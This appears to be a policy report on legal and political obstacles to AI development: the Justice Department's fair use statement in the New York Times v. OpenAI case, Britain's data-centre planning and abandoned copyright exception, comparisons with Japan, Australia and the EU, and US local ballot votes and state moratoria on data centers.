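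The argument's legal basis is also uncertain, because none of the four fair use factors mentions security. The department tries to fit security under the fourth factor, citing *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court weighed the public benefits of copying against the owner's losses. But the Court also asked whether those benefits related to copyright's concern with creative expression, and better missile targeting has no such connection. The department answers that creative and security benefits overlap, since officials can use a model to draw conclusions from the facts in news articles. Sag would be surprised if a court cited national security as its reason for interpreting fair use a particular way, though he thinks judges may consider it without saying so.

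**Transformation.** The department's main legal argument has four steps:

1. A developer collects works, trains a model on them and then lets people use the model. Each stage may raise its own copyright question.
2. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court required judges to examine the specific use that an owner challenges, so training needs its own analysis.
3. During training, the developer copies articles so that the model can learn statistical patterns in language. Articles inform or entertain readers, which is a different purpose.
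4. Training is therefore highly transformative, and a few outputs that reproduce an article don't change that.

The department adds that copying entire articles doesn't count against OpenAI, because the public never sees the training copies. It takes this reasoning from *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the Second Circuit held that it was fair use for Google to scan whole books for its book search because it showed users only short snippets. Unlike the Third Circuit's decision, this ruling binds Stein, because the Second Circuit is the appeals court above his.

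The department calls Chhabria's reasoning on dilution "deeply flawed" because he treated training and output as one use and counted competition from works that copied nothing. It notes that the writer Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and argues that if dilution counted, she would have owed him money every time she published. The example supports the principle that copyright does not protect a style, but it is a weaker answer to Chhabria's point about scale, since Didion could not write thousands of books a day. The department replies that only elected representatives should rewrite copyright principles to suit a new technology.

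It also attacks the Copyright Office's support for dilution and notes that Perlmutter is challenging her removal. It argues that her view deserves no deference because the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) to interpret statutes for themselves. Under the same ruling, Stein has no reason to defer to the Justice Department either.

The department warns that requiring licenses for training could create an oligopoly, because perhaps only the largest technology companies could pay for them. Small developers would drop out, and most of the money would go to old media companies with large archives. Ross's closure gives this warning some support, and digital-rights groups make a similar point. But OpenAI and Microsoft, which would be among the companies most able to pay, oppose licensing. This suggests that they expect to lose more from the fees than they would gain from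 having fewer rivals.

How much they would pay depends on the price and on how many works need a license. Sag's 2025 submission notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. By his estimate, *The New York Times* would need about 158,500 years to print that many. For a rough upper limit, suppose a developer paid the Anthropic settlement's rate of $3,100 a book for the same amount of text, at 130,000 tokens a book:

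15 trillion / 130,000 = about 115 million books

115 million × $3,100 = about $360 billion

Actual fees would be much lower, because the settlement was for piracy and most training text comes from web pages, which are worth less than books. A developer could also license only the best sources. But even at 1 percent of that price, licensing would cost $3.6 billion, which is more than a university could raise, though a leading laboratory could.

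### What the government left open

The statement covers only training. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* notes that the department took no position on how OpenAI acquired and stored the works or on outputs that reproduce them. These omissions matter because acquisition cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, and OpenAI also faces claims that it used pirated books. Sag (2026) argued in October, in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, that an unsavory source should count only as part of the fourth fair use factor and not as a separate use. If Stein agrees, OpenAI would avoid the reasoning that hurt Anthropic.

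Sag agrees with most of the statement but thinks it separates training from output too strictly. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them. He writes that it would be very artificial to judge the training without looking at the imitations. In his view, a model's usual output can show what the training was for, but a few reproductions obtained through unusual prompts prove little.

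OpenAI has evidence for this version of the test. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in a sample of 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). But this count doesn't include close paraphrases, and a reader who gets a good paraphrase may have no reason to open the article.

### The rights holders' reply

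Thomson Reuters was the first to have to answer the statement, because Ross sent it to the Third Circuit while their case was pending. The company told the court that the statement did not support Ross's defense, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The judges ruled for Thomson Reuters four weeks after the department filed the statement in New York. The department had written about models that generate text, so the ruling doesn't show that its argument will fail in New York.

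The news publishers set out their case in a 76-page brief on October 23. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) lists their three main arguments: training on their articles is not fair use, retrieving articles to answer users' questions is not fair use, and putting articles online does not amount to consent to copying. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers accuse the technology companies of wanting to copy entire articles freely.

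Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the copying. Stein could consider the training copy alone, which nobody reads and which replaces nothing. The publishers describe the same copy as the first step in building a product that competes with their newspapers, which makes its purpose look much less new. Users never saw the copied headnotes in *Ross* either, but the company still lost because it was building a competing product.

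Retrieval is a more immediate threat to publishers than training. When a chatbot looks up current web pages and repeats what they say, the user may get the news without visiting the newspaper's site. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued in a brief supporting neither side that OpenAI's training was probably fair use but its reproduction of web pages probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Stein could accept the department's whole argument about training and still rule against OpenAI on retrieval.

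### Waiting for Judge Stein

The Justice Department filed the statement under Section 517 of Title 28, which lets it "attend to the interests of the United States" in other people's lawsuits. Unlike in the xAI case, the department does not claim it can end the suit, and Sag writes that Stein is free to ignore the filing.

The government's statement is also one of many filings, though most judges would give it more attention than an investor's or a trade group's. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6. On October 30, OpenAI published favorable quotations from 20 filings, including the government's.

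In September both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. They had finished their written arguments by November 24, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), and Stein still had to schedule a hearing. He may well give each side part of what it wants, for example by finding that training is fair use and sending the claims about piracy or retrieval to trial.

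### What a loss would do

If Stein rules against OpenAI on training, the company can appeal to the Second Circuit and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. That could take years, and the consequences in the meantime would depend on the remedy.

The news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, by Rijo's count. If every work qualifies, statutory damages would be $8.1 billion at the minimum of $750 per work and more than $1.6 trillion at the maximum of $150,000. The law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, so a judge might award damages for each issue of a newspaper instead of each article, which would reduce the total considerably.

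An order to stop using the models would slow OpenAI far more than damages would. Copyright law allows such orders, and even the destruction of infringing copies, but neither is automatic. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test the Second Circuit has since applied to copyright, a judge must consider whether money would be enough and whether an order would harm the public interest. The government's security argument would fit that test much better than the four fair use factors. The department has already argued in its statement that a few reproduced articles could not justify cutting off the models or imposing massive liability. So even if OpenAI loses completely, it may have to pay damages but not shut down its models.

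### Why the president can't reverse it alone

Sag argues in a 2025 submission that only legislation, not regulation or executive action, could undo a ruling that training isn't fair use. The Copyright Act supports his view. It gives owners their rights and leaves courts to decide what is fair, and no agency has a general power to declare a use lawful. The president's pardon power covers federal crimes, so it can't cancel damages that a company owes to an author.

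But Sag's argument leaves out one power the government has. Under Section 1498 of Title 28, when a contractor infringes a copyright while working for the government and with its consent, the copyright owner can't sue the contractor or get a court order to stop the infringement. The owner can only sue the United States for money, in the Court of Federal Claims.

Section 1498 is the closest thing in copyright law to an override that officials can use without Congress or a judge. If the Defense Department hired OpenAI to train a model for classified networks and authorized the company in writing to copy whatever text it needed, authors could seek compensation from the government but could not block the training.

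It has serious limits. The work must be for the government, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of private users plainly isn't, even if the Pentagon also buys it. The government must also consent, and the US Department of Justice says in its statement that it does not contend that it authorized any of the copying in the OpenAI suits or that the copying was for its benefit. Courts in patent cases have sometimes accepted consent given after the fact, so officials might change their minds, but they would still have to show that OpenAI had been working for the government.

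The last limit is cost, because Section 1498 entitles copyright owners to full compensation, including the minimum statutory damages. If the government somehow took responsibility for all 10.8 million works, taxpayers rather than OpenAI could owe the $8.1 billion. The section could protect a particular military model at an acceptable cost, but it is a poor way to protect a commercial industry.

### Bills in Congress

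Congress could completely override a court ruling against AI developers by amending the fair use section of copyright law or adding an exemption for training. Permitting future copying would be easier than canceling claims that copyright owners already have, because the owners could argue that canceling them took their property without compensation.

The best-known bills on training would instead help rights holders:

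- **The TRAIN Act**, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let an owner who suspects that a developer used a work obtain a subpoena for the training records. If the developer refused, courts would presume that it had copied the work.
- **The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act**, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let people sue companies that train on their copyrighted works or personal data without express consent. This would be a new claim, separate from copyright, so winning on fair use might not protect a developer.
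- **The CLEAR Act**, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, would make developers tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they used before they release a model.

The first and third would not change fair use but would make it easier to sue, since copyright owners often can't tell whether a model was trained on their work. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would go much further and in practice require permission for most training.

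All three bills have sponsors from both parties, which suggests that a bill to protect developers would meet resistance from both. A Republican senator who supports faster permits for data centers may still want songwriters in his state to be paid. The White House has not asked Congress to declare training lawful, perhaps because it expects to win in court, or because it fears what Congress would add. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, possibly before Stein rules.

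## Planning and copyright in Britain, with comparisons abroad

British ministers can override these obstacles more easily than an American president can. They can approve a building that the local council has refused, and a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually change statutes, including copyright law. Since 2024 the government has used its planning powers to help data centers, although it conceded after being sued that one approval was unlawful. It also proposed a copyright exception for AI training, but withdrew its support after musicians, authors and newspapers opposed the idea.

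### How ministers can approve a data center

In September 2024 the government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, a category that also includes water and energy. The designation is mainly about resilience. It gives operators closer contact with the security agencies and more government help in an outage or cyberattack, but it does not grant planning permission.

The government argues that Britain needs more data centers for economic growth and to have enough computing power under British control. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) estimates that the country needs 6 gigawatts of AI data center capacity by 2030, partly so that the health service and the armed forces don't depend on computers overseas. Britain has about 2 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds, according to *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for members of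 Parliament. The British target is smaller than the 10-gigawatt campus that SB Energy plans in Ohio.

Local councils decide most planning applications, and they often have little reason to welcome a data center. A £10 billion campus at Blyth, in northeast England, should create only about 400 permanent jobs on site. Until December 2024, England's national planning policy did not mention data centers. Councils must now give substantial weight to the national need for them.

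If a council still refuses, or a developer would rather avoid it, ministers can take the decision themselves:

- **On appeal.** A planning inspector normally hears a developer's appeal against a refusal, but the minister can take it over.
- **By calling in the application.** The minister can remove an application from the council before the council decides it.
- **Through the national infrastructure regime.** A developer can ask the minister to treat its data center as a nationally significant project, like a power station. The Planning Inspectorate then examines the application and a minister decides it.

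Data centers became eligible for the national regime on January 8, 2026, according to Travers Smith's *Planning Data Centres in the UK*. The regime appeals to developers mainly because a single order can replace planning permission and several other consents, so fewer people can stop a project. Speed is a weaker attraction, since projects in the regime took an average of 4.2 years to win consent in 2021, up from 2.6 years in 2012, according to an earlier edition of *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2025). Parliament has since shortened the consultation requirements, but a developer with a local council that supports the project would probably still apply to the council.

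Ministers must decide these applications in line with a national policy statement, and the one for data centers is still a draft. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) is open for comment until January 8, 2027. The draft contains a presumption in favor of consent, according to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of the draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026). A committee of MPs began taking written evidence on December 4, including on whether the proposed 100-megawatt threshold is right (UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026)).

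Ministers have acted before the text is final. They have admitted a campus beside the M40 motorway in Buckinghamshire to the regime, according to SEC Newgate's *Data centres are no longer invisible, and that changes everything*. They also issued a direction on a campus in Norfolk on December 4 (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026)).

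### AI Growth Zones and the wait for power

An AI Growth Zone is an area the government has chosen for very large data centers, with room for more than 500 megawatts. Developers there get faster grid connections and cheaper electricity. The government had designated five zones by November 2026. At 500 megawatts each, they would provide 2.5 gigawatts, or about 40 percent of the 2030 target.

The government invited councils and companies to propose sites and received more than 200 applications. It favored places with spare grid capacity and a supportive council, and asked for a clear plan to get planning consent by 2028. Choosing sites this way avoids local refusals, so ministers have less need to overrule them. The first zone, at Culham in Oxfordshire, has a large power supply because it used to house an experimental fusion reactor. Paducah has a similar advantage.

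Some zones may change little. EuropeanPowell (2026), in *Zoned by the Applicants*, writes that ten data centers in the North East zone already had planning permission six months before the government announced the zone, and that nobody planned any others. The £20 billion of investment the government announced was an official estimate of the amount needed to use the site's electricity, and no company had committed the money. These findings come from a report by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, which EuropeanPowell advised. Even if they are right, the zone could still help by speeding up the grid connection.

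That help may be worth more than planning permission. A minister can overrule a council with a single letter, but doing so won't build a substation or lower the price of electricity. Clark and colleagues call grid connections a key bottleneck and say permission to connect can take years. They also cite the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, which found that powering a data center costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States.

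In October 2026 the government offered developers the Data Centre Covenant. It is voluntary, but a "strategic" data center must meet its tests to qualify for quicker access to the grid. Developers must cover the energy costs they create and report their energy and water use every year. They must also agree on a plan for local investment, which can pay for things like transport and parks (Woollacott, 2026, *Data Centre Covenant*). The covenant also sets an efficiency standard, under which a new campus whose computers draw 100 megawatts should draw no more than 130 in total.

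The British government is offering "exceptionally strategic" data centers permission to run on their own generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. xAI did the same in Mississippi and ended up in court.

The covenant is partly a response to growing local opposition. The government has softened its terms for communities but kept its aim. In November, the growth minister said data centers would continue as "essential infrastructure" projects (Chen (2026), in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

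### The Iver case

Buckinghamshire Council refused permission for a 147-megawatt data center on a former landfill site at Iver, Buckinghamshire. The site is in the green belt, the ring of land around a city where planning policy strongly discourages building. In October 2023, the minister then in charge of planning also refused the project. The council had argued that without any national policy on data centers, it could not accept that this one had to be built on green belt land.

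The developer, Greystoke, then submitted a 90-megawatt design, which the council also refused. In July 2025 Angela Rayner, then deputy prime minister and responsible for planning, approved it. She accepted that the building would "materially alter" the character of the land but found that the balance favored approval, according to Henley Standard's *‘Serious logical error’ in approving Iver data centre, Government admits*. The new design was smaller and the Labour Party had replaced the Conservatives in government, so the approval can't be attributed to the new planning policy alone. But the policy did remove the council's argument that no national policy existed.

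Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, challenged the approval in the High Court in August 2025. They said Rayner had ignored the data center's vast demand for electricity and water, according to Leigh Day's *Legal challenge launched over government approval of Buckinghamshire hyperscale data centre* (2025). Foxglove (2026) notes that her letter contained one paragraph on power and environmental impact.

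The case depended on environmental impact assessment, which resembles a NEPA study in the United States. Officials first "screen" a project, and if they decide it is likely to have significant environmental effects, it needs a full assessment before approval. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, Greystoke had submitted no assessment, relying on the precedent of larger data centers nearby. Rayner approved the project without one.

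On January 19, 2026, three days before a hearing, the government's lawyers admitted a "serious logical error" and agreed that the court should quash the approval, according to Leigh Day, the claimants' solicitors. At the hearing, the claimants' barrister said the government had failed to consider fully how the data center's electricity supply would affect the climate (Parke, 2026, *Government concedes it wrongly granted planning permission for Iver data centre*). The error seems to have been relying on promises of clean power that weren't binding. Officials can't skip the assessment on the basis of a measure that the developer is free to drop.

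In March, Gowling WLG expected the court to quash the permission by consent (*Government Concedes Buckinghamshire Data Centre Judicial Review*, 2026). Greystoke kept defending the case until April, when it accepted that a contract with the council must make its environmental measures binding. Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026) calls this a precedent for all data centers, but it is at most a practical one, because a concession does not bind a judge in another case.

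The lawsuit therefore improved the terms of the project but may not stop it. Global Action Plan complained in April that residents would still live beside the data center. When a court quashes a minister's decision, the case normally returns to the minister, who can approve the project again after a proper assessment. The claimants also gained time, as nine months passed between the approval and Greystoke's concession. Since BAAJA, opponents of an American project can no longer count on such a delay under NEPA.

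The 90-megawatt Iver data center would fall below the proposed 100-megawatt threshold for the national regime, though the 147-megawatt version would have exceeded it. Projects of Iver's size will still start with the council unless ministers lower the threshold.

### The proposed copyright exception

British copyright law has a fixed list of exceptions and no equivalent of fair use. The exception for text and data mining covers only noncommercial research, so a company that copies protected books in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a license. In 2022 the previous government proposed a broad exception for commercial use, but dropped it the following year after the creative industries objected.

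On December 17, 2024, the Labour government opened a consultation on four options, which DLA Piper (2026) summarizes:

- keep the law as it is
- require a license in every case
- allow data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out
- allow data mining for any purpose unless the owner opts out, with rules to make developers more transparent

The UK government preferred the copyright exception with an opt-out. In an impact assessment, it argued that existing law failed on owners' control of their work, transparency about its use, and developers' access to data.

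Under the proposed opt-out, developers could have used a work unless its owner refused, whereas they must now find the owner and ask. Refusing is hard on the internet. A photographer can do it with a machine-readable notice on her own website, but a magazine that bought the picture might not use such a notice, and neither might the hundreds of people who repost it. A developer could collect the picture from any of those pages without seeing her refusal.

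Musicians, authors, film-makers and newspapers campaigned against the plan. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest, and newspapers ran the campaign's slogan on their front pages. Paul McCartney and Elton John became the plan's best-known opponents. Few AI companies were enthusiastic about it either. OpenAI told the government that opt-outs had proved hard to implement elsewhere and asked for a broad copyright exception instead.

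About 11,500 people and organizations responded to the consultation. The government later reported that 88 percent of those who used the online form wanted licenses to be required in every case, and only 3 percent chose the government's preferred option. The respondents were not a representative sample of the public, and the campaign had urged its supporters to respond. Still, ministers could see from the figures how little organized support they had.

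### The fight in the House of Lords

Opponents tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt mostly with data sharing and contained no copyright exception. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords as an independent, proposed an amendment requiring AI developers to disclose which copyrighted works they used. She wanted to help copyright owners enforce their existing rights, as the TRAIN and CLEAR bills in the US Congress would.

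The Lords can delay a bill, but the elected Commons almost always prevails. On May 12, 2025, peers backed Kidron's amendment by 272 votes to 125. The Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed it, partly on the ground that it would cost public money. Peers passed three more versions by early June, each by a majority of more than 100, and the Commons rejected each one. The Lords gave way on June 11, and the bill became law eight days later.

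Peers did not get the disclosure requirement they wanted, but they gained time. The act required the government to publish an economic assessment of its options and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. Ministers would have struggled to legislate for an exception before then, and their support for it was already weakening. In May 2025, sources close to the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said that the opt-out was only one of several options, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*.

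In early March 2026 a Lords committee recommended a licensing-first approach, with compulsory transparency about training data and no copyright exception for commercial data mining, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. On March 18 the government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, said that the government "no longer has a preferred option". DLA Piper attributes the government's refusal to endorse any of the four options to thin evidence and differences between other countries' laws.

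The government hasn't ruled out an exception or any other option (Osborne Clarke, 2026). Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) reports that ministers plan to gather more evidence and watch developments abroad before making new proposals. Creators have not won new protection. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government replied in August that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a review.

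By October 2026 it was unclear which minister was in charge of the subject. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture and media committee, asked the government that month which department now had the lead. She also asked when a consultation on digital replicas of artists, which had been due that summer, would begin.

### Why the economic argument failed on copyright

Ministers used much the same economic argument for both policies. The planning minister, Matthew Pennycook, told MPs in November 2025 that data centers were "integral to delivering the UK industrial strategy" (Parallel Parliament's *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025)). But on copyright, the people who stood to lose could make an economic argument too. Official estimates put the creative industries' contribution to the economy at about £124 billion a year,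 while the trade body techUK puts data centers' contribution at £4.7 billion. The comparison is unfair to AI because the smaller figure leaves out AI companies and the firms that use their products, but it shows why ministers couldn't present the copyright dispute as a choice between economic growth and sentiment.

Opponents of the copyright proposal were also better organized than opponents of data centers. Data centers mostly anger the people who live near them, and those people have to fight them one site at a time. The copyright proposal threatened every publisher, record label and newspaper in the country at once, including the newspapers that cover the government.

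The expected benefit was uncertain too. In its assessment, the government said that existing law might limit growth but that its effect on the economy was unclear. One reason for doubt is that developers can train models abroad. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but during the 2025 trial it dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, since the model did not store Getty's pictures. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

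If the ruling stands, a developer can train a model in Texas and sell it in London without a British copyright exception. The exception would matter only to companies that want to train in Britain. High electricity prices would discourage many of them anyway, so copyright is probably not their binding constraint. Copyright matters more to a British start-up with no foreign office, and to a government that wants models trained in Britain.

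Institutions also made some difference. One minister could approve the Iver data center, but a copyright exception needed legislation, which peers had shown they would resist. They could only have delayed a determined government, because the Commons can pass most bills without the Lords' consent after about a year. The government had the votes to override copyright but chose not to use them. The rule survived because people outside the government defended it, which the fragility argument allows for.

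### Japan and Australia

Other governments have reached different answers, as the table shows.

| Place | Rule on commercial AI training | Can owners opt out? | Direction in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | License generally required | Not needed | No preferred option |
| Japan | Broad exception since 2019 | No general right to | Exception remains |
| Australia | No specific exception | Not needed | Government considering opt-out models |
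| European Union | Exception for text and data mining | Yes | AI Act extends the opt-out to models trained abroad |

Japan adopted its copyright exception in 2018, and it took effect in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT was released. It allows anyone to copy a work for a purpose other than enjoying the ideas or feelings expressed in it, including to analyze data for profit. The exception does not apply where copying would "unreasonably prejudice" the owner's interests. Japan's culture agency said in 2024 guidance that a company may not rely on the exception to train a model to reproduce particular works, or to copy a database that the owner sells for analysis.

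Japanese legislators passed the copyright exception when few artists had reason to worry, so they did not have to override opposition for the sake of generative AI. Opponents now have to change a law instead of blocking one. The exception has not given Japan a leading AI developer, and the strongest models come from American companies that faced years of copyright litigation. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that permissive copyright law is not what makes a country a leader in AI.

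On October 26, 2025, Australia's government ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which an official economic advisory body had floated that August. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July 2026 AI companies were offering billions of dollars in data center investment in return for permission to train on Australian work, and that the governing Labor Party was split. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replied that month that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control" (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026).

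The refusal looked less firm by autumn. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reports leaked slides in which officials tested opt-outs. A letter to Albanese from rights holders, published by the News Media Alliance (2026), describes another reported idea, under which developers would be safe from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of licensing deals. EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026) reports that at the end of October the Australian government was consulting on models that would let copyright owners use digital protections to block AI training.

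Australia supports the fragility argument better than Britain does. Within a year of ruling out a copyright exception, the Australian government was considering something close to one, and companies offered data centers as the main inducement. But the government has not changed the law, and an arrangement that made developers pay would preserve part of what copyright protects.

### Can the EU's rule limit an exemption elsewhere?

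Under a 2019 directive, the European Union allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. For work published online, the owner must reserve it in a machine-readable form. Britain considered a similar opt-out.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. Recital 106, part of the act's explanatory introduction, says the copyright requirement applies wherever the training took place. Its stated aim is to stop companies gaining an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) presents the recital as an obstacle to the position the US government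 took in New York.

Suppose a developer in Texas trains a model on copies of a French newspaper that has opted out. An American court may call that fair use, and a future American statute might permit it. If the EU can apply its rule to the model, the developer still has to respect the opt-out or keep the model out of Europe. Removing a newspaper from a finished model is difficult, so the developer would have to leave it out from the start or train a separate model for Europe. Most developers would probably find it cheaper to follow the European opt-out everywhere.

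The legal basis for this is uncertain. A recital helps judges interpret a law but cannot create a duty that the articles don't contain, and Article 53 does not mention training abroad. Copyright is also territorial, so EU copyright law does not normally govern copying in Texas. A developer could argue that it has complied with that law because no copying took place in the EU. The Commission's best answer is that Article 53 regulates a product. The EU can refuse to admit a toy because of how a foreign factory made it, and on this view it can likewise set conditions for a model.

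The European Commission enforces Article 53 of the AI Act, and the Act gives authors no right to sue under it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it must first find the violation, and developers' public summaries only have to name the largest sources scraped, so a small publisher may never learn that a company ignored its opt-out.

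Some developers have accepted the rule in part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits them to obey machine-readable opt-outs when they collect data from the web. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still comply with Article 53 but can try to demonstrate compliance in another way.

Authors may do better with ordinary copyright suits in Europe. In November 2025, a week after the High Court's ruling on Getty, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorized German song lyrics and that this was copying not covered by the data-mining exception. If higher courts agree, a model that contains such text could infringe copyright wherever a company stores it in the EU, even if the company trained it entirely in America. Such claims would not depend on Recital 106, but they would protect only works that the model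 has memorized, which are a small part of its training data.

Even under strict enforcement of Recital 106, developers would have far more freedom than under a license requirement, because they could still train without payment on any lawfully accessible work whose owner had not opted out. The rights holders who wrote to Albanese say that European opt-outs don't work in practice. They have an interest in saying so, but a photographer whose picture circulates on other people's websites would have as much trouble opting out in France as in Britain.

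## State and local refusals of data centers

A British minister can approve a data center that the local council has refused, but no US federal official can do the same for a project on private land. In 2026 many American counties, cities and towns refused data centers, some by popular vote, and President Trump could do little except argue against the refusals. On August 31 he wrote that communities that reject data centers would "end up being backwards and poor", according to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026). Nine weeks later, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local contests.

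### The votes of November 3

CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, also lists 41 measures and sorts them by type.

| What voters decided | Number | Where | Result |
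|---|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Partial bans, including bans on large data centers only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
| Six-month moratoria | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Passed |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Passed |
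| Advisory votes against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Advisory votes in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Failed |
| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | Wilmington, Ohio (4); Boulder City, Nevada | Failed |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Failed |
| Extra review of large projects | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Failed |

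Nine of the industry's 40 defeats were advisory. Most of the others change what a developer may build or what it must do first. The Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). That limit still allows a small data center for local businesses but rules out a campus for training frontier models.

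Betz (2026) writes in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were worried about electricity costs, local control and the pace of construction. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers in the state, which already has more than 200.

### Four votes and the projects behind them

Monterey Park, a city just east of Los Angeles, adopted one of the strictest measures in June. Voters approved it by 10,321 to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. It bans data centers throughout the city and has no end date, and only another vote can reverse it. Residents had been fighting a proposed data center at 1977 Saturn Avenue. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports that the ban stopped at least one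 data center that was nearly ready to build.

Janesville, Wisconsin, chose a milder rule in November. The city now needs voters' approval before it can allow a project costing more than $450 million on the undeveloped parts of a site where General Motors once built cars. In March the council was considering a proposal from Viridian Partners for an 800-megawatt campus of 11 buildings there, estimated to cost $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia. The developer must now win a citywide vote as well as a council majority. Under Wisconsin law, the council cannot repeal a voter-initiated ordinance in its first two years unless voters agree.

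In April, residents of Port Washington, also in Wisconsin, approved restrictions on future data centers by about two to one, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). The vote came too late to affect the city's largest project, a $15 billion campus that Vantage plans to build for OpenAI and Oracle. At 3.5 gigawatts, the campus would use more than four times as much power as the one proposed in Janesville.

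The industry's only win on November 3 was a limited one in Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted on the procedure for approving large developments. The measure would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any such project. It lost by 325 votes to 105, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, presents Harwood as the one town that voted for data centers, but the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital is building there would have gone ahead either way. The mayor said the requirements would have been too expensive for a small city and would have affected other businesses. Supporters of the measure blame its defeat on the campaign against it, according to Minot Daily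 News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

### State pauses and lost tax breaks

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62 requires the state's environmental department to stop processing discretionary permits, such as those for air pollution and wetlands, for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a one-year pause for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

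Under the order, New York's data center moratorium ends when state officials finish an environmental study. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that the pause will last up to a year, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) points out that the study has no deadline. The law firm also notes that local governments can keep issuing permits. A data center on a dry site with grid power might therefore need no permit from the state environmental department. One that used its own gas turbines, as xAI did in Mississippi, would need an air permit and would have to wait.

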